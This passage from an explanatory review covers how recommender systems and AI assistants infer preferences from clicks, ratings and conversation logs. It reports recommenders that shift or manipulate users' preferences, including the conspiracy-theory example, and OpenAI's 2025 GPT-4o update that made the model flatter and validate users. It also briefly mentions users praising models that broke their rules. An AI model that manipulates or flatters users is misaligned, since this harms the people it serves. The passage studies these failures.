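Weighting gives rare events a large influence on the estimates. In the first example, each click on B adds 10 to B's total, while each click on A adds 1.1 to A's. With 20 clicks from 100 showings, the 95 per cent confidence interval for B's click rate runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. If the site had shown B only ten times and people had clicked twice, the estimate would still be 20 per cent, but the interval would run from about 3 to 56 per cent.

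Clipping can limit the noise by setting a minimum for the chances used in the formula. With a minimum of 5 per cent, a click on an item with a 1 per cent chance of appearing gets a weight of 20 instead of 100. The estimate for that item becomes steadier, but on average it is five times too low. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping helped when they had few clicks. They also found that overestimating small chances did little harm, while underestimating them could do a lot. Schnabel and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights rather than by the number of visits, which usually reduces the noise but adds a small bias.

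A small randomised experiment deals with the cause of the problem. If the site shows B on 1,000 randomly chosen visits, it can measure a click rate of 20 per cent to within about 2.5 percentage points. However, some people will see worse recommendations. If B's click rate were 5 per cent, the site would get about 50 fewer clicks than if it had shown A. Joachims and colleagues limited this loss by using the swaps only to measure the effect of position, and then learned what people wanted from ordinary clicks.

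A navigation app could randomise its suggestions too. Suppose it suggests the ring road to a random half of drivers and the town centre to the other half. Seventy per cent of the first group take the ring road, compared with 10 per cent of the second. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the app suggests, the difference means that 60 per cent of drivers follow the suggestion. The other 40 per cent take the same route whatever the app suggests, with 10 per cent of all drivers taking the ring road and 30 per cent the town centre. The ring road's share among these drivers is therefore 10 out of 40, which is the 25 per cent given at the start.

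The experiment still would not show which road the followers would choose on their own. To find out, the app could offer some drivers both roads without highlighting either, although one would have to come first on the screen. It would also be wrong to send people on much slower roads for an experiment. If the app randomised only between routes within two minutes of each other, the results would show little about how drivers weigh larger delays against scenery or tolls.

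### Training on behaviour the model caused

Suppose the navigation app retrains every week and then suggests whichever road most drivers took. If it first suggests the ring road, 70 per cent of drivers take it, so the app suggests it again. If it first suggests the town centre, the 60 followers and 30 of the free choosers go that way, so 90 per cent of drivers in the log take the centre route. With the same drivers, the app would keep suggesting whichever road it suggested first.

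Both versions would pass a test on held-out trips, since one predicts 70 per cent of trips correctly and the other 90 per cent. *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023) warns that biased feedback can make test results on stored data differ from those on live users.

The strength of such a loop depends on how the system uses the log. Suppose a site starts by showing item A on 90 per cent of visits and item B on the other 10 per cent, and people click on A 10 per cent of the times they see it and on B 20 per cent. In 1,000 visits, A gets 90 clicks and B gets 20. If the site then shows only the item with the most clicks, B never appears again. If it instead shows items in proportion to their latest clicks, A's share falls to 82 per cent, then 69, 53 and 36, so B overtakes it in the fourth round. But if people liked the two items equally,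 A's share would stay at 90 per cent, and its early lead would look like a lasting preference.

Google uses its learned rewards to suggest routes in the app, so later logs will contain trips that those rewards influenced. Barnes and colleagues do not report what happens after repeated training. Drivers who ignore the suggestions provide some protection, as they did in Nottingham. This protection is weaker where drivers do not know the area, because they have less reason to depart from the suggested route.

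### When the system changes what people want

All these corrections assume that people have preferences the system did not create. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally when she joins a music service. The service plays her mostly jazz for a year, and she comes to choose jazz three times out of four. A randomised test at the end would measure her taste correctly, but it would not show what she would have liked without the service.

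Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such changes before a company introduces a new recommender. They train a neural network on past records of what a system showed people and what they chose. The network estimates each person's current preferences and predicts their next choice. The researchers then feed the network's predictions back into it to simulate how someone's tastes would develop under a different recommender. The method assumes that the analyst already knows how preferences lead to choices, which is often doubtful.

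To judge whether a change is a cause for concern, they compare it with changes they consider safe. One candidate is how a person's tastes would develop if the recommendations were random, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender. The measure of a shift is

Σ (value of each chosen item to the person now − its value under the safe preferences)

If a jazz album is worth 8 to the listener now but would have been worth 5 to her after a year of random music, it adds 3 to the total. The measure does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so someone who learned to love opera through the service would also get a high score. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

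In simulations that Carroll and colleagues published in 2022, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed everyone's preferences towards the same point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did this less. The long-term system scored 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences. The users were simulated, so these figures do not describe any real service. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

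Measuring the change would still leave open which preferences a system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change:

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he dislikes them, and seeing one counts as −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one counts as +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three showings add up to

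−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that maximise clicks over time implicitly use this kind of score. Having them plan fewer steps ahead can weaken the incentive to change users' preferences, but it can also create other incentives.

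Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and have no incentive to help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allows influence that seems wrong or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

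They also point out that the mathematics does not determine whether the influence is bad. If the example used opera instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers would describe a man who sits through one dull evening and then enjoys opera for the rest of his life. Most people would judge the two cases differently, although a log of Bob's choices could look the same in both. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose tastes are changing, even without a theory of which tastes should count.

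## Do clicks and conversations with AI assistants show what people want?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that websites are mistaken when they treat clicks and viewing time as signs of what people want. For example, a party guest might eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that someone will take it away. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. Correcting for exposure would not prevent this mistake, because it would only show how many chips people eat when a bowl is in front of them.

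### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person scrolling through a feed of posts or videos as two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self remains interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v to it on average. Every item also takes time that the deliberate self values at W, because the person could be doing something else. Once the deliberate self has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the person can't leave until the impulsive self doesn't move straight on to the next item.

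The average length and benefit of a visit are then

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the items viewed while the deliberate self is interested, and the terms with p cover the extra items viewed before the person manages to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The table shows what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

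| Feed | p | q | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.90 | None, since the person stays away | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

Visits to two of these feeds last 14 items, but people get seven times as much benefit from one as from the other. A company that sees only visit length can't tell which of the two it is running. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits grow longer until the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the longest visits has zero benefit. In this example, that feed has a p of 5/6 and visits of 15 items.

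Moreish content isn't always bad for people, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that each increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.04 to the value of an item. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to 4.2 when p reaches 0.8. Visit length is therefore a good guide to benefit only in the first part of this range.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so its error does not come from trying to earn more from advertising. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general difficulty as predicting one thing while hoping for another. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences.

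The model is theoretical, and its numbers do not come from any real feed. It also assumes that the deliberate self decides whether to open the app and knows what a visit will be worth on average. Under that assumption, how often people return is a better sign of benefit than how long they stay, but many people also open apps without thinking. Treating the deliberate self's wishes as the real ones is a normative assumption, and Mindermann and Armstrong argued that such assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour.

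### The Twitter audit

Researchers can check whether engagement matches people's wishes by asking them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The site ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

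A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order. For each one, they answered questions about its tone and their own feelings, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary.

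| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, but they preferred the newest political tweets to the ranked ones. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's experiments, which found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site. They conclude that the ranking serves people's revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly in politics.

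The gap for political tweets is statistically clear but not large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the newest ones would be rated higher than one from the ranking about 55 per cent of the time. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study does not show whether anyone's attitudes changed for longer than it took to answer the questions.

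Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person, of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had picked, almost entirely because the list left out tweets from the person's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed at about the same level. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side among them.

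### Quick choices and prejudice

Some kinds of behaviour may reveal wishes better than others. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that quick choices contain more prejudice than slow ones, and that programs trained on quick choices learn that prejudice. In their first experiment, 981 people each picked four films from a list of 42. Beside each film was the name of a stranger who was said to recommend it. The researchers chose names that suggested a particular race and gender and assigned them to films at random, so the names carried no information about the films.

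Some participants had 15 minutes and a calm clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants in the calm group were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the name suggested someone of their own group. In the rushed group, the difference was 3.1 points. (They picked about 18 per cent of the films recommended by people from other groups.)

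The researchers then trained one program on the rushed choices and another on the calm ones, and had each rank films for new people. On average, the program trained on rushed choices ranked films from a person's own group 2.7 places higher, while the one trained on calm choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not find the same pattern in people's choices. Participants favoured their own group by 0.8 points when calm and 0.5 when rushed, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The programs still favoured the participants' own group, by 1.9 places after calm choices and 3.3 after rushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a program averages over many similar choices, which removes random variation and reveals small differences. Ranking can then magnify them. If a program predicts that people will pick one film 18.5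 per cent of the time and another 18 per cent, it ranks the first film higher every time.

The researchers also studied two lists on Facebook. News Feed ranks posts, which people mostly scroll past quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users in a separate survey said they thought more carefully about those decisions. In the United States, 662 users rated posts among the first 60 in their News Feed. Among posts that people rated equally, those by friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the study compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no difference in the friend suggestions in either country.

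The two lists differ in more than speed, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. For friend suggestions, the researchers also asked how familiar the person was, which isn't the same as how much the user wanted to befriend them. Agan (2025) has since registered further online experiments to test the idea.

People are not always more open-minded when they choose slowly. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, people saw fewer tweets from their political opponents. People may avoid the other party deliberately, even if their racial prejudice is a reflex.

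### The case for counting clicks

Clicks have a large practical advantage because services collect them from all users all the time. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms rarely observe what their users say they want. Surveys also take people's time, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

Survey answers contain errors too. Participants in the Twitter audit answered questions about some 20 tweets, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out that the participants grew tired. People also use rating scales differently. Agan and colleagues found that Black participants tended to give higher ratings, so they adjusted each person's ratings by that person's average. People may also give answers that make them look good. Agan and colleagues tried to prevent this by not telling participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked guessed that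 it was.

People can also say they want something without giving anything up for it. Suppose someone asks a music service for more opera but switches it off within a minute on ten quiet evenings. Their behaviour is probably a better guide to what they want than the request. If they instead listen to opera all weekend and play pop only when too tired to choose, the request may be the better guide.

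Collecting more clicks doesn't correct the error if the clicks are misleading. A survey of 400 people has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If people click on a kind of video ten points more often than they want to see it, the survey will be more accurate than a billion clicks, unless its answers are also biased by more than a few points.

Agan and colleagues propose combining the two. A service would survey a small number of users and calculate, for each kind of content,

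correction = stated value − value suggested by clicks

Suppose clicks suggest that people value celebrity gossip at 7 out of 10, but people in the survey rate it at 4. The service would subtract 3 from the score of every gossip item, including for users it never surveyed. Without a survey, it could compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as pausing on a post and writing a comment. If gossip gets more pauses than most posts but fewer comments, people probably value it less than the pauses suggest. This assumes that the two behaviours differ mainly in how much thought they take, but people may also enjoy gossip without having anything to say about it.

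### What people tell an assistant after a bad answer

People can tell an AI assistant what is wrong with its answer, whereas they can only scroll past a video they dislike or press a button. Conversation logs therefore contain both behaviour and something like unprompted survey answers. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for such feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations that went beyond a single question and answer. Of the 223 that remained after offensive and non-English ones were removed, 77 contained feedback.

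| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | The same question in other words | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Complaints are much more common than praise, perhaps because a complaint can get the user a better answer and thanks cannot. This makes silence hard to interpret, because a user who got what they needed and a user who gave up may both close the window.

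Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to find feedback in the whole collection, and it extracted 173,859 examples. In the conversations that the researcher had read, the model flagged 134 cases, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real ones. If the same share were correct throughout, only about 75,000 of the extracted examples would be feedback by the researcher's standard. Some of the errors were debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, then asked whether they could build it on their own computer. The second question could be a new request or a sign that the first answer was incomplete. As with web searches, it is often unclear where one task ends and the next begins.

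### Turning a complaint into a training signal

Developers can use these reactions in several ways:

- They can train a program to predict which answers get a thumbs-up, then use its predictions as a reward.
- They can train the assistant to imitate answers that users praised.
- They can have a language model rewrite an answer that drew a complaint, then train the assistant to favour the new version.
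- If a user edits a draft, they can treat the edited text as better than the original.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models to imitate 8,448 conversations with positive feedback. A human judge who did not know which model had written which answer preferred the trained versions in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons. But the comparisons were with the same models before any training in conversation, so they cannot show whether the positive feedback mattered. Training on other conversations might also have helped. *WildFeedback* (2024) also aims to align language models using feedback from users' own conversations.

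In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied rewriting to WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who shared their logs in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. A language model classed 26.5 per cent of the users' messages as new attempts at a request with some feedback, and only 1.25 per cent as praise. After the fifth message in a conversation, the share of new attempts with feedback rose to 83 per cent.

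For each complaint, a model wrote a new answer that took the complaint into account. The researchers then adjusted the assistant to make the following probability as high as possible across all the pairs of answers:

P(new preferred to old) = σ(β × [log(π(new)/π₀(new)) − log(π(old)/π₀(old))])

Here π(new) is the chance that the assistant writes the new answer, π₀(new) is the same chance before training, β sets how strongly changes in these chances count, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If β is 1 and training has doubled the chance of the new answer and halved the chance of the old one, the odds in favour of the new answer are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

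This is the softmax choice rule for two options, with the change in each answer's log-probability as its reward. The rule fits someone who compared two answers and picked one. But the user in the log saw only the old answer, and a model wrote the new one later, so the "choice" is an assumption about what the user would have picked. To make that assumption more plausible, Jin and colleagues discarded new answers that a scoring program rated below the old ones.

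In their main experiments, the researchers wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama, a model from Meta, write new answers to go between them. The old answer in each pair was therefore not the one the user had complained about. A user who told ChatGPT that its answer was too short might now appear to be complaining about a long one.

The trained models nevertheless followed instructions and suited individual users better than the models they were compared with. In a separate test on reasoning problems, feedback raised average accuracy from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. This feedback came from simulated users, who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong. Human experts had already marked those steps, so the feedback was far more reliable than ordinary complaints.

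### Mixed results from real complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested more directly whether the content of complaints helps. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint included and once with only the original request. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. The table gives the models' scores after training on WildChat; higher is better. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing, while WildBench has longer requests from real users.

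| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint improved scores on short questions but lowered them on WildBench's longer, more realistic ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already precise. A model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

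Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), who had extracted feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, offer a different explanation in a reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints do improve answers, but that the language models used as judges don't detect the improvement. They took 500 good answers and made four flawed versions of each, for example by reversing a cause and its effect. They asked two models to improve the 2,000 flawed answers, with and without feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for the large model and from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent for the small one.

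Yet the judge, a still stronger language model, chose the answer the large model had written without feedback in 38 per cent of cases and the one written with feedback in 27 per cent, with the rest tied. Even when only the answer with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55 per cent of the time. For 1,000 complaints from real conversations, that figure was 34 per cent.

The planted errors are good evidence that such judges can miss real improvements. The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another automatic check to decide whether an answer had dealt with the complaint. That check agreed well with human readers on the planted errors (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). It also measured whether an answer had followed the user's complaint, which is easier for a model that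 has read the complaint. Since the study compared revised answers rather than models trained on them, it doesn't fully explain the lower WildBench scores.

### Whose wish is it?

In the same study, a language model screened the complaints from real conversations and judged that only 47.9 per cent should affect the answers given to other people. A human reviewer checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 86 per cent. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. That is useful to know about this user, but an assistant that drew a general lesson from it would start giving everyone vegan recipes.

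Jin and colleagues try to match such wishes to the right person. They use a language model to summarize what each user likes, based on the user's past conversations. The assistant then learns to tailor its answers to this summary, called a persona. For users who never complain, the researchers generate 64 possible answers to a request, score them with a program that takes the persona into account, and use the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training pair.

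According to the personas of 5,000 users, 60 per cent wanted expert-level answers and 24 per cent wanted answers for beginners, while 85 per cent liked a serious tone and 5 per cent a casual one. These figures may reflect people's tasks more than their general preferences. Someone who uses an assistant only to write reports at work will seem to like a serious tone, but they might want jokes when using it to plan a party. Jin and colleagues did notice that some people's preferences vary by subject. For example, a person might want detailed steps in mathematics but quick advice on daily life.

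Users can also be wrong when they object to an answer. Suppose an assistant answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and users object to half of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. In 1,000 answers, they object to 50 wrong ones and 45 right ones. If the assistant improves until 98 per cent of its answers are right, they object to only 10 wrong answers but 49 right ones. About five in six objections are then mistaken, even though the users are as careful as before.

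Another source of noise is that many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that tries to reduce this noise when a model learns from its own answers and the messages that follow them. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email about a project and then asks for the product of 27 and 4. The method hardly changes the model in response, because the second request contains no information about the email. The method would not help with a message that is relevant but mistaken.

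### Praise and the GPT-4o update

Praise from users can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. They noticed that many users were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Training a model to repeat every answer that users praised would therefore teach it some of the behaviour its developers were trying to prevent.

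On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, which included flattering users as well as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the assistant changes over time. Its longer account, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, adds that the update used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

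An invented example shows how this can happen without any error in the ratings. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and gets a thumbs-up half the time, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time. If the thumbs have no weight, training favours the candid answer. If they make up more than a third of the total, it favours the flattering one, which wins by 0.75 to 0.65 when they make up half. The users correctly report how they feel at that moment, but some may feel differently after investing their savings.

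OpenAI also had evidence that might have prevented the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company went ahead because trials with users had gone well. Those trials could not provide an independent check on the thumbs ratings if both measured how users felt shortly after an answer. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would require following the same people for longer and deciding how to measure their satisfaction.

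OpenAI's account is the main source on the cause, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to confirm it. The withdrawal still shows a limit of treating each rating as a separate choice, since many users who had liked individual answers may have disliked an assistant that always agreed with them.

### Screens and keystrokes

A conversation log covers only what someone brings to an assistant. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes software that tries to learn about a person from everything they do on a computer. Its Screen Observer, which runs on Macs, takes a screenshot after the person types or clicks. A model that can read images then describes in text what changed on the screen and what the person did across up to ten screenshots. Other parts of the software can add notifications, and developers could extend it to sound or health data.

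Such a record could fill some of the gaps in narrower logs. The student whose browser history showed only course notes might also have the exam date in a calendar and a message to a friend about the pass mark. The software could then connect the reading to the exam. But a fuller record contains more behaviour that the person never meant as an example.

Some of that behaviour consists of mistakes. People click on the wrong button, open the wrong file or, like the person in Steinhardt and Evans's example, keep resetting forgotten passwords. A program that learned to operate a computer by copying these records would copy the mistakes too. Keystroke records help here because people often correct themselves. If someone types a wrong date and immediately replaces it, the correction is good evidence of which date they wanted.

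Deleted words are harder to interpret when they are not errors. Suppose someone begins a reply to an invitation with "I can't face another dinner", deletes it, and writes that they would love to come. The deleted words suggest that they don't want to go, while the final message suggests that they do. Both may be true if they want a quiet evening but want to keep a friend more. An assistant that declined the next invitation because of the deleted words would be acting on a thought that the person had decided not to act on.

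Someone who reads a contract for 40 minutes without typing or clicking will produce no new screenshots, and neither will someone who leaves it open and goes to lunch. If a child watches cartoons on the computer for half an hour, or a colleague takes over the keyboard to fix a problem, the software will attribute their activity to the owner unless it recognises that the user has changed.

People also have aims they would rather keep private. An employee may look at job advertisements during a break, or someone may research an illness they have not told their family about. The software might infer the aim correctly and still do harm by acting on it. Suppose someone is planning a surprise party on a shared computer. If a welcome suggestion has a value of 1 and spoiling the surprise has a value of −20, the assistant should make the suggestion only if the chance of spoiling the surprise is below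 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. To estimate that chance, it would need information about who else might see the screen.

The screen also shows messages from other people, who may not know that software is reading them. When a friend writes about a divorce, the record contains the friend's wishes and worries along with the device owner's. The owner cannot consent to the recording on the friend's behalf.
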